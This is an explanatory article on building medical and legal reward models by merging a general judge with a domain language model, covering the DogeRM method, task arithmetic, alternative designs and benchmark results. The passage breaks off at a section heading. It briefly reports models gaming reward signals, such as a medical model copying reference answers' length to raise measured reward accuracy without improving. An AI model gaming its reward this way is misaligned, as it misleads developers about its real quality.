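# Building medical and legal reward models by combining a general judge with a domain model

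## What is a reward model, and why is it hard to build one for medicine or law?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. Its scores then replace human judgments during training, which produces too many answers for people to read.

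Reward models are part of a wider technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, generate answers, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no learned reward model because a program checks the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running code against its tests.

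### Learning from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person has labelled as better. Developers ask for comparisons partly because people compare two things more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to an observation Thurstone made in 1927.

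To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Now let x be the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

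−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Minimising the average of this over all the pairs is the same as maximising the probability of the labellers' choices under the model.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of whether a three-year-old who is taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) can also take a compound cold medicine. Suppose one answer warns that the cold medicine may also contain acetaminophen, so the doses add up and can damage the liver, while another says the two go well together. A physician picks the first. An untrained reward model scores the first answer 0.4 and the second 1.2. The difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17 (with natural logarithms). After some training, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is now 2, σ(2) is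 about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. The correction to the model's weights also shrinks, because it scales with the slope of the loss. The size of that slope is 1 − σ of the difference, which falls from 0.69 to 0.12.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out. Training also compares only answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning. It doesn't show that an answer is safe, and a hospital could not simply adopt "anything above 1" as a pass mark.

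(A warning for anyone who checks the formula against Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, the paper that proposed combining a general reward model with a specialist language model. They print the loss with σ applied to each score separately and the subtraction done afterwards. That expression has no value whenever the rejected answer scores higher, which is exactly when training needs it, so it is most likely a misprint.)

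### What the score is for

Developers use the finished score in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, the third step above, which uses the score to permanently change the policy's weights. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy trains, it drifts towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

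The other use is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lin and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per problem in their mathematics and code experiments. Best-of-N is simple and easy to undo, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and even a perfect reward model can't pick a correct answer if all N are wrong.

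### A number or a verdict

Reward models come in two designs. A discriminative reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, while the replacement, a small linear layer called a "head", turns it into a single number. The loss above is for training this design, which is also the one Lin and colleagues modify.

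A generative reward model keeps the original output layer and produces its judgment as text. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability of the word "yes" as the score. More often, the model writes a critique and then a verdict or score, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. A general-purpose chatbot can do this with a suitable prompt and no special training, though training helps. Training does not work with every starting model, however. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open set of human preference data, reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct yielded a good discriminative model but not a good generative one, which required switching to a model trained to reason before it responds.

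The difference matters in medicine and law because a written critique offers a reason that a reader can inspect and a doctor, for example, can dispute. A bare number gives no reason. Jin and colleagues argue that a single number fails the regulatory and trust requirements of medicine, though they work for a medical data company and have their own multi-score design to promote. Generative judges also have faults, and those that Pan and colleagues list include a bias towards text that the judge itself produced and a sensitivity to which of two answers comes first.

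Whatever a reward model's design, researchers usually test it by its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would get about 50%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and it weights every pair equally, so failing to penalize a fatal dose counts the same as failing to penalize a clumsy paragraph.

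Two other aids to judging are common in professional fields. A reference answer is an authoritative answer that the judge can compare with the candidate answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. For the cold-medicine question, one of Jin and colleagues' criteria requires the answer to clearly point out the overlapping acetaminophen and the liver damage it can cause. The legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, from the legal AI company Harvey, award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented or irrelevant material.

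### Why medicine and law are harder

Labels for general-purpose preferences are cheap. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

Lawyers cost more. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge drafts that a language model had written for 30 realistic legal tasks. The lawyers produced 1,530 pairwise comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores in about 242 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that this time was worth $48,500, though some of the lawyers worked pro bono. The estimate assumes $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms and $125 an hour for those who came through a data company. A rubric score took a median of 4.73 minutes and a comparison 1.92, so a median comparison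 would cost $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that roughly 100,000 carefully selected, human-checked pairs are enough to train a strong general reward model and would cost $50,000 at an assumed $0.50 each. Yang and colleagues valued about 3,000 legal judgments at nearly the same sum. Some of those judgments also need repeating because lawyers do not always agree. In Yang and colleagues' study, each lawyer's preferred quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task only 66.2% of the time, though the lawyers had generally seen different versions of the drafts, which may account for part of the disagreement.

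Physicians' labels can be slower still. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten licensed physicians assess pairs of medical answers against detailed rubrics. Each pair took about 30 minutes and earned the physician $4. That rate of $8 an hour is low, but the time alone would rule out a large dataset, because 50,000 pairs would take 25,000 hours of physicians' work. Geng and colleagues built a training set of about that size by having language models write and apply the rubrics, while physicians reviewed and corrected batches of 500.

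The price of expert labels varies widely. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots on Chinese civil cases, reports paying $15 an hour to reviewers with master's degrees in law and $7 to undergraduates. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to check automated judges with fewer human labels, cites up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist. Rates depend on the country, the expert's seniority and whether the figure is a wage or an imputed fee. In every case, careful labeling takes up the time of professionals who also have patients or clients to serve.

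Labellers without domain expertise cost less than experts, but they may be unable to judge specialist answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that on some specialist prompts, such labellers could not easily tell which answer was better. It used language models with search tools instead, as the only practical option short of paying experts. Professional errors tend not to show in the text, so a contract review that misses one clause reads as smoothly as a complete one.

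Geng and colleagues describe a medical case in which a couple who lost a pregnancy to a structural defect in the fetus ask whether a new prenatal blood test is good news. Two answers interpret the risk figures correctly. One explains that the earlier defect is generally not chromosomal, and that the scan at 18 to 20 weeks is the test to watch. The other is warmer, but claims more than fifteen years' experience of reading such reports, which no language model has. The false credential disqualifies the second answer under the physicians' rubric, but Geng and colleagues suspect that ordinary labellers would often have preferred it for its confident tone. They chose the case to illustrate their own method, so it shows how the mistake can happen, but not how often it does or whether experts' own preferences reliably track safety. A reward model trained on the wrong choice here would reward invented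 credentials, and a later reader might act on the advice that came with them.

Some tasks can be checked automatically, which gets around the shortage of experts. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward models on Chinese legal tasks, uses rules to score answers that predict a criminal sentence. Questions without a checkable result required much more work. Legal annotators wrote rubrics from reference answers, and a language model scored the candidate answers against them. A human annotator then verified every pair of answers, and pairs on which the human and the model disagreed were discarded.

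Court outcomes are an unreliable way to grade legal briefs. Yang and colleagues explain that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side. Medicine has multiple-choice exams with definite answers, but those test recall of facts. Jin and colleagues observe that what makes an answer good depends on the setting. In an emergency, it has to convey urgency and warn of the risk in time, while for a chronic illness, complete follow-up advice matters more.

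Medical and legal reward models need preference labels from experts, which are slow to collect and which laypeople and simple programs generally can't supply. Specialist language models are plentiful, because anyone with a body of medical or legal text can train one without asking experts to compare answers, and many are free to download. Lin and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of a reward model that has learned general preferences with those of a language model that has learned the field. This requires no new preference labels for training, but they still needed a small set of labelled pairs to decide how much the specialist should count in the average. They tried the method on mathematics and code, where answers are comparatively easy to check, and named medicine and law among the fields they had not explored.

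## How is a general judge combined with a domain model?

Lin and colleagues call their weight-averaging method DogeRM, short for domain knowledge merged reward model. In the main experiments, their general judge was a reward model based on LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. They trained it on 10,000 instructions and then on UltraFeedback, a set of general preferences from GPT-4 rather than people. The domain models also started from LLaMA-2 7B. Two were published models that other researchers had trained on mathematics, and Lin and colleagues trained a third on programming problems.

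The two models need a common starting point because averaging combines weights by position. The first weight in one model is averaged with the first weight in the other, and the result makes sense only if both weights have similar functions. This isn't guaranteed for models trained separately from scratch. Suppose a layer has two units, and in one model the first unit responds to doses and the second to tone. Another model could have learned the same two things in the opposite order and behave identically. Averaging the two models would produce a pair of units that each respond to a bit of both. Models that start from the same pre-trained weights mostly avoid this problem, because specialised training (fine-tuning) usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves each unit with roughly the same function.

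This restricts the choice of models. A hospital couldn't average a medical model from the Qwen family with a reward model from the LLaMA family, however good each was. The DogeRM group ran into this restriction in a follow-up, *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They merged a text-only reward model with a model that also processes images, but left out the Qwen family because they had no suitable Qwen-based reward model. Popular base models do have many descendants, though. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) counted more than 3,000 models on the Hugging Face site that started from a single version of BERT, an older language model.

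### Merging the weights

A language model of this kind has three parts. The embedding layer is a table with a list of numbers, or vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The transformer layers do most of the computation and turn those vectors into features, the model's internal description of the text. The output layer, which in the reward model is the scoring head, reads the final features. Lin and colleagues treat each part differently:

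1. In the transformer layers, they take a weighted average of every pair of matching weights: θ_merged = λ · θ_domain + (1 − λ) · θ_reward. Here θ stands for the weights, and λ, the merging weight, is the domain model's share, from 0 to 1.
2. They apply the same formula to the embedding of every token that both models have. If only one model has a token, they copy its embedding unchanged.
3. They keep the reward model's head as it is and throw away the domain model's output layer.

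The combined model is the same size as the original reward model, apart from any added tokens, and takes the same compute to run. The formula also extends to more than two models. To combine mathematics and code in one judge, Lin and colleagues gave each of the two domain models a share of 0.2 and the reward model 0.6.

Whoever combines the models has to choose λ. Lin and colleagues tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, reported their main results at 0.35, and recommend staying between 0.2 and 0.5. Li and colleagues used 400 labelled pairs to pick a value, with another 100 to break ties, and found that the best settings differed between benchmarks. At the pace of Geng and colleagues' physicians, labelling 400 medical pairs would take 200 hours, far less than a full training set would need.

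Merging takes little computing. Li and colleagues produced merges at 11 values of λ in about an hour and a half on CPUs, and testing them took about as long on a GPU. But Lin and colleagues needed only about ten hours to train their general reward model, so for models of this size, merging mainly saves labeling.

### The same merge as a sum of changes

Consider a single weight. Suppose it is 0.50 in the pre-trained model, 0.60 in the reward model and 0.90 in the domain model. With λ = 0.35, the merged weight is

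0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.315 + 0.390 = 0.705

Ilharco and colleagues introduced another way of looking at such sums. They subtract the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights and call the difference a task vector, written τ. It records what the training changed. For this weight, the reward model's change is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 and the domain model's is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The merge then becomes

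θ_merged = θ_base + (1 − λ) · τ_reward + λ · τ_domain

which gives 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.50 + 0.065 + 0.140 = 0.705, the same as before. The two formulas always agree, because the shares λ and 1 − λ add up to 1 and so leave exactly one copy of the base. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents in several domains, writes its merges in this second form, and points out that each weight's merged value depends only on the values at that same position.

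The second form shows the drawback of averaging. The merged model keeps 65% of what the reward model learned and 35% of what the domain model learned, so the judge loses part of its training even where the domain model has nothing to add. For example, if the medical training had left this weight at 0.50, the merged value would be 0.565, and the reward model's change of 0.10 would have shrunk to 0.065.

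The domain model's influence on the merge depends on how far its training moved the weights, as well as on λ. In the example, it has a 35% share but supplies 0.140 of the total movement of 0.205, or about 68%, because its training moved the weight four times as far as the general judge's did. A heavily trained domain model could therefore dominate a merge even at a modest λ.

Once the merge is a sum of changes, the shares no longer have to add up to 1. Li and colleagues tried a version that multiplies both changes by the same λ. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the plain average, and setting it to 1 keeps both changes in full, which would take the example weight to 1.00. They also tried two methods that remove some changes before adding the rest. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the models change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total.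 DARE drops changes at random with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p to compensate. With p = 0.8, the reward model's change of 0.10 would become 0.50 one time in five and zero otherwise. In the original DogeRM experiments, Lin and colleagues used the weighted average for simplicity.

### Why averaging can work

It is a little surprising that merging the two models' weights works. Neural networks are not linear, so there is no general reason to expect a model whose weights lie between those of two others to behave like something between the two.

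Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested whether models with a common ancestor behave this way. They averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models, gave the same inputs to the merged model and both originals, and compared the features layer by layer. The merged model's features were close to the average of the originals' features, in both direction and length. With f for the features at a given layer and θ_1 and θ_2 for the two models' weights,

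f(λ · θ_1 + (1 − λ) · θ_2) ≈ λ · f(θ_1) + (1 − λ) · f(θ_2)

Zhou and colleagues call this property cross-task linearity. They found it in image classifiers and in T5, a text model. In small image networks, it became stronger with longer pre-training, and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. The second result is mildly encouraging for merging a judge with a medical model, since scoring answers and predicting medical text are quite different tasks. But they don't claim that the property is universal, and they didn't test reward models.

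The weight changes from different kinds of training may also mostly avoid interfering with each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), so moving the weights along one hardly moves them along another. They suspect that this is why adding the vectors causes so little interference. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports near-orthogonal changes in language agents, even though the agents had trained on tasks from the same benchmark. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) argue that the crucial property is what they call weight disentanglement, which roughly means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task.

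To score a medical answer, a composed reward model must combine medical knowledge with the ability to recognize a good answer. The image experiments required less, because each input belonged to one task, such as classifying a satellite photograph or a traffic sign, and the merged model only had to keep both skills. If disentanglement kept a reward model's two skills perfectly separate, the model would have both but wouldn't use one to inform the other.

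The closest precedent is an experiment that Ilharco and colleagues call a task analogy. They wanted a model that could tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones without any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the change produced by training on labelled Amazon reviews, added the change from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the change from training on unlabelled Amazon text:

τ_Yelp sentiment = τ_Amazon sentiment + (τ_Yelp text − τ_Amazon text)

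They tried this with three sizes of T5, then repeated it with Yelp and Amazon swapped. In all six cases, the combined model beat the one trained only on the other site's labels, by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, and fell slightly short of a model trained on labels from the target site. DogeRM applies much the same idea to preferences instead of sentiment and a specialist field instead of Yelp, but leaves out the subtraction. However, general helpfulness and sound medical advice may have much less in common than positive restaurant and product reviews, which use many of the same words.

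### The unchanged head

Ilharco and colleagues worked with models whose fine-tuning added no new output layer. For models with a new layer, they suggested merging only the shared weights, but left this for future work. DogeRM merges models this way, which creates the method's weak point. The reward model's head is a list of weights, w, with one for each of the final features, h, and the score is the weighted sum of those features, w · h. Training fitted w to the reward model's original features, but merging changes the features without changing w.

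Cross-task linearity gives a rough idea of the consequences. If it holds at the last layer, the merged model's score is approximately

(1 − λ) × (w · h_reward) + λ × (w · h_domain)

The first part is the old reward model's score, scaled down. The second part is the score from a hybrid that puts the reward model's head on top of the domain model's layers, a combination nobody has trained. This approximation extends Zhou and colleagues' finding to a case they didn't test. If the approximation holds, domain knowledge can affect the ranking of two answers only through the hybrid's score.

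In the cold-medicine question, the general judge gives 0.4 to the answer that warns of a double dose and 1.2 to the one that doesn't. If the hybrid gives them 2.5 and 0.5, then at λ = 0.35 the merged scores are 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 2.5 = 1.135 and 0.65 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.955, so the safe answer now scores higher. But if the head can't separate the answers using the domain model's features, and the hybrid gives both of them 1.5, the merged scores are 0.785 and 1.305 and the mistake remains. If the hybrid scored unsafe answers higher, merging could even reverse rankings that the general judge had got right.

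The domain model's fact about acetaminophen therefore helps only if it affects the features that the head gives weight to, and in the right direction. Shared ancestry makes this more likely, because both models' features started out the same, but doesn't guarantee it. The approximation would also explain why Lin and colleagues saw accuracy fall at large values of λ, since only the hybrid is left at λ = 1.

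Merging can also shift the general level of the scores. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is how many bananas are in a picture. The text-only reward model gave the better answer 1.40. After merging, the same answer scored 1.34 with weighted averaging, 5.58 with task vectors and 7.99 with TIES. The shift did no harm here, because the text-only model had scored the worse answer higher and all three merged models scored the better one higher. But a developer who had set a threshold on the old scores, or had balanced them against a second judge's, would have to reset the threshold or balance after merging.

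One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the head and the features together. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) do this without merging, by training a single reward model on labelled pairs from one domain and unlabelled text from another. A second head, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart, while the rest of the model learns features that make this difficult. The reward head therefore learns from features that look similar in both domains. In some tests, they transferred preferences on legal questions from Reddit from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. The method requires a full training run, and making two domains look alike may blur distinctions that matter in one of them. For example, a confident tone that is harmless in a film recommendation can be dangerous in a diagnosis.

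### Keeping the models separate

A developer can also leave both models intact and combine what they produce. The simplest way is to add their scores:

r_total = a · r_general + b · r_domain

where a and b set the balance. The models need no common ancestor, since only their scores meet. But a domain model isn't yet a judge. Somebody has to make it one, either by training it on expert preferences or by prompting it for a verdict.

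The two scores also need a common scale. Suppose a medical judge marks answers out of ten and gives the two cold-medicine answers 8 and 3. Adding the general judge's 0.4 and 1.2 gives 8.4 and 4.2, so the general judge barely affects the result. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes how a company's in-house language model was built, reports a similar problem in an experiment that trained a model on two kinds of task at once. Each kind had its own automatic checker, and the developers rescaled one checker's rewards to match the range of the other's.

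Merging weights roughly approximates averaging outputs and takes less compute. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this, and *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several experts inside one reward model to make it harder to exploit, presents its merge as an approximation to an ensemble. Adding scores requires running two models on every answer, but it keeps each model's score. If the combined judge approves a dangerous answer, an auditor can check whether the medical judge missed the danger or the general judge's high score outweighed the medical judge's low one.

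Routing uses one judge at a time. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, trained five small reward models, each on a different preference dataset, and a router that picks one of them for each prompt. To add a sixth domain, a developer would train one more reward model and retrain the router, without changing the other judges. The five judges and the router have 1.11 billion weights in total. A single model with 435 million weights, larger than any one of the judges, had about the same average accuracy. Every judge needed labelled pairs from its own domain, so routing does not avoid the expense of building specialist judges.

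The router can be tiny. *MoDEM* (2024) describes a system that sends questions to specialist models for health, mathematics, science or coding, using a router about 0.42% of the size of the largest specialist. These specialists answer questions rather than judge answers, but the same kind of router could choose a judge. For specialist tasks, *ScoutRoute* (2026) sends a prompt to the designated specialist unless another model's predicted competence is higher by more than a set margin.

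Some prompts belong to more than one field. "Can my employer dismiss me for taking epilepsy medication?" is both a legal and a medical question, so a router that picks one judge will leave part of the answer without a specialist check. *MedRouter* (2026) avoids this by deciding separately whether to call each medical specialist, though again the specialists are models that answer questions rather than judge answers. During training, the router's reward is +1 when the specialists' help turns a wrong answer into a right one, and −0.5 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. This reward requires questions with a known correct answer, so it can't be used for much of the open-ended advice that reward models are needed to score.

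An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise frozen model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses W + B · A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many. Namgoong and colleagues also built their five judges and the router as adapters on one shared model, which cut the total from 1.11 billion weights to 197 million but made scoring slower because the model had to switch between adapters.

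Those adapters needed preference labels too. A developer could instead train an adapter on ordinary medical text and attach it to the general judge beneath the existing head. This would avoid the need for expert labels but bring back the mismatch between head and features. The change would be easy to undo, because switching off the adapter restores the original judge exactly.

Li and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which one model passes text to another. Their image model described a picture, and the text-only reward model then scored the answer using the description. In medicine, a domain model might list the drug interactions relevant to a question before a general judge scores the answer. The two models could come from different families, and a pharmacist could read the list. However, the general judge would have to use the list well, and an error in it could make the score wrong.

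Merging is the hardest of these methods to inspect. Anyone who kept the original reward model can easily remove the domain model, and someone who has only the merged weights, the domain model and λ can reverse the arithmetic: (0.705 − 0.35 × 0.90) / 0.65 = 0.60. Without the domain model, 0.705 could have come from any number of combinations. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) treats recovering the original specialists as a research problem. A merged model also has no separate medical part, so there is no medical score to look up when the judge makes a mistake. However, merging needs few labels and adds no computation to each score, which is a considerable advantage in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores a very large number of answers.

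| Method | Same ancestry needed? | Labels from the field | Computing cost | Removing or inspecting the domain part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging weights | Yes | A small set, to choose λ | A few hours of arithmetic, then one model per answer | Easy to remove if the original files survive; no separate score to inspect |
| Adding scores | No | A small set to set the balance; many more if the domain model needs training as a judge | Two models per answer | Drop one score; both scores are visible |
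| Routing | No | Preference pairs for every specialist judge, and domain tags for the router | One judge and a small router per answer; storage for every judge | Delete a judge and retrain the router; the choice of judge is visible |
| Adapter | Yes, it fits only its own base model | Preference pairs for a judging adapter; a small test set for one trained on plain text | A short training run, and some switching time | Switch it off; compare scores with and without it |
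| Cascade | No | None to build it | The domain model writes text before the judge scores | Leave out the text; anyone can read it |

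## How well has merging worked where it was tested?

Merging made reward models much more accurate on mathematics benchmarks, but the gain was much smaller when the merged model chose among a real policy's answers. Nobody appears to have published a test of merging in medicine or law. Most of the evidence still comes from the 2024 DogeRM paper.

Lin and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs with separate categories for chat, difficult chat ("Chat-Hard"), safety, mathematics and code. Each mathematics pair sets a reference solution against a wrong one from GPT-4, and each code pair sets a correct program against a buggy one. They also ran a best-of-16 test, in which the reward model picks one of 16 answers from a LLaMA-2 chatbot to each problem, and the score is the percentage of picks that are correct. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school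 mathematics) and MBPP (simple Python exercises).

The table gives the results in percent. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are the two published mathematics models, and MAmmoTH2-Plus is a later one built on Mistral 7B, an open model from another developer. The merging weight λ is 0.35, except in the two-domain merge, where each domain model has a share of 0.2. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper's tables.

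| Reward model | Maths pairs | Code pairs | Chat-Hard | Safety | GSM8K, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 judge alone | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| with the code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – |
| with MAmmoTH and the code model | 85.2 | 83.0 | – | – | 39.5 |
| Mistral judge alone | 55.0 | 93.5 | – | – | 44.2 |
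| with MAmmoTH2-Plus | 85.0 | 92.6 | – | – | 46.6 |

Merging produced large gains on the mathematics pairs with two different base models, but those gains were a poor predictor of gains in use. The Mistral judge improved by 30 points on the pairs and by only 2.4 on GSM8K. On the pairs, merging with MAmmoTH improved the LLaMA-2 judge more than merging with MetaMath did (17.0 points against 11.4), but the two did about equally well on GSM8K.

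Part of the difference arises because no judge can improve best-of-16 results on problems where all 16 answers are wrong. Style may also contribute. The two answers in a RewardBench mathematics pair have different authors, so a judge could score well by preferring answers that look like reference solutions. That wouldn't help in best-of-16, where the same chatbot writes every candidate. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), which studies medical models that read images, documents this shortcut in training. When reference answers were the preferred side of each pair, the model copied their length without becoming more accurate, while its measured reward accuracy rose. Lin and colleagues didn't train on RewardBench pairs, so style is only a possible explanation for their result. A medical benchmark that paired textbook answers with chatbot errors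 would raise the same concern.

On MBPP, the score was 17.2 both before and after merging with the code model. Lin and colleagues say the chatbot rarely wrote a correct program for the judge to find, which limited how high the score could go. Their sampling settings probably made this worse. They drew the programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's answers nearly identical, whereas for GSM8K they used 1.0. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence for or against merging.

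On GSM8K, Lin and colleagues also didn't compare the merged judge with a simple vote for the most common final answer, only with the unmerged judge and the best possible choice. In medicine, voting is hard to beat. *MedPRMBench* (2026) scored 64 candidate solutions per exam question with a reward model trained to judge medical reasoning step by step. Weighting the votes by these scores added only a small signal to the plain consensus, and the size of that signal depended on the policy. Voting doesn't work for open-ended advice, where no two answers match, so a reward model would be more useful there.

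### Was it domain knowledge that helped?

Lin and colleagues argue that the gains depend on which domain knowledge is merged in, because they found that mathematics models helped more with mathematics and the code model more with code. Their table supports the claim about mathematics. On RewardBench's code pairs, however, merging with MetaMath scored 85.7, higher than the 84.3 from merging with the model they had trained on programming.

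The evidence for the code model comes from the other benchmark, Auto-J Eval, where GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. On code, the code model scored 82.1% and the mathematics models scored 79.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 84 pairs, in which case the code model judged two more pairs correctly. The mathematics scores are consistent with a set of 32 pairs, so the rise from 84.4% to 87.5% after merging would be a single pair.

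Mathematics training may improve careful step-by-step reasoning, which also helps a judge spot bugs. That would be useful, but a hospital wants a judge with medical knowledge, such as facts about acetaminophen. Lin and colleagues didn't test a merge with a model from an unrelated field at the same λ, which would help separate the effect of better reasoning from that of domain knowledge.

Lin and colleagues also merged the judge with both MAmmoTH and a code model. This merge beat the unmerged judge on mathematics and code, and they conclude that models from related domains can work together. But the merge with MAmmoTH alone did as well on the mathematics pairs and slightly better on the code pairs and GSM8K. Adding the code model brought no visible gain on RewardBench, although MAmmoTH kept its full effect on the mathematics pairs with a smaller share of the merge. Lin and colleagues leave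 combinations of unrelated domains, which would include medicine with law, for later work.

A case study of individual code pairs shows both corrections and new mistakes. In one problem, a function must count how many times someone has to lower a bucket to empty a row of wells. The correct program rounds up and the buggy one rounds down. The judge chose wrongly before merging and correctly afterwards. But it also got four problems wrong that it had previously got right, including one about the derivative of a polynomial, even though the merge was meant to add technical knowledge. In overall accuracy, a new mistake and a new correction cancel out, though they might not in a clinic.

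### Would training on the same few labels do as well?

Choosing λ takes a small labelled set, so Lin and colleagues tested whether it was better to train the reward model on that set directly. They found that merging worked much better. When they fine-tuned the LLaMA-2 judge on the Auto-J mathematics pairs, its accuracy on those pairs rose from 84.4% to 90.2%, but it barely changed on RewardBench mathematics (68.2% to 68.7%) or GSM8K (35.3% to 35.2%). Training on the Auto-J code pairs also produced a large gain on the training pairs and none elsewhere.

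This comparison favours merging more than it should. If the mathematics set has 32 pairs, one pass in batches of eight updates the weights only four times. The learning rate was also a tenth of the one used for the original reward model. The experiment shows that a few dozen pairs are too few to teach a judge mathematics. It doesn't compare merging with training on a few thousand expert pairs, which is the choice a well-funded medical developer would face.

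The recommended range for λ, 0.2 to 0.5, comes from trying different values on RewardBench itself. Lin and colleagues also measured the average score gap between better and worse answers. As λ increased, the gap on mathematics widened and then narrowed, while the gap on code narrowed throughout, even where accuracy improved. They suggest that the original judge was already good at code. A narrower gap doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, but it can matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

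### The safety scores

Lin and colleagues say that merging caused "no significant degradation in other domains," but scores on Chat-Hard and Safety both fell. Chat-Hard, which includes pairs designed to mislead automatic judges, fell from 47.6 to between 44.5 and 45.6. Safety, which tests whether a judge prefers refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless ones, fell from 44.6 to between 43.5 and 43.9.

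Safety scores fell by about one point, which could be noise, since no margins of error are given. More importantly, the unmerged judge already scored below chance on Safety, so it had little safety judgment to lose. Its small decline doesn't show how merging would affect a general judge that scored 90.

Lin and colleagues discuss the losses more openly in the appendix than in the main text. They acknowledge there that the LLaMA-2 merges dropped in both categories, and report that the Mistral merge improved on Chat-Hard but scored lower on Safety. This means Safety scores fell in all four single-domain merges. They connect this with another group's finding that removing safety data from a reward model's training improved its reasoning, which suggests that the two abilities compete. That would be a problem for medicine, where the same judge needs both.

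In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) started with a more capable judge, a seven-billion-weight reasoning model that nobody had trained to judge. When prompted to compare RewardBench answers, it scored 71.9 on safety, 86.6 on mathematics and 86.8 on code. Training it to judge mathematics raised its mathematics score to 96.4 but lowered its safety score to 68.9. Adding code training lowered the safety score to 68.0, and it recovered only when they added safety training, which raised it to 82.2. They used reinforcement learning instead of merging, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it makes the small drops in DogeRM harder to dismiss.

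Their starting scores are also much higher than DogeRM's. With no training as a judge, the reasoning model beat every LLaMA-2 merge on both mathematics and code. Merging would now have to improve on a much stronger general judge, and the 2024 experiments don't show whether it can.

### Why mathematics and code are a favourable test

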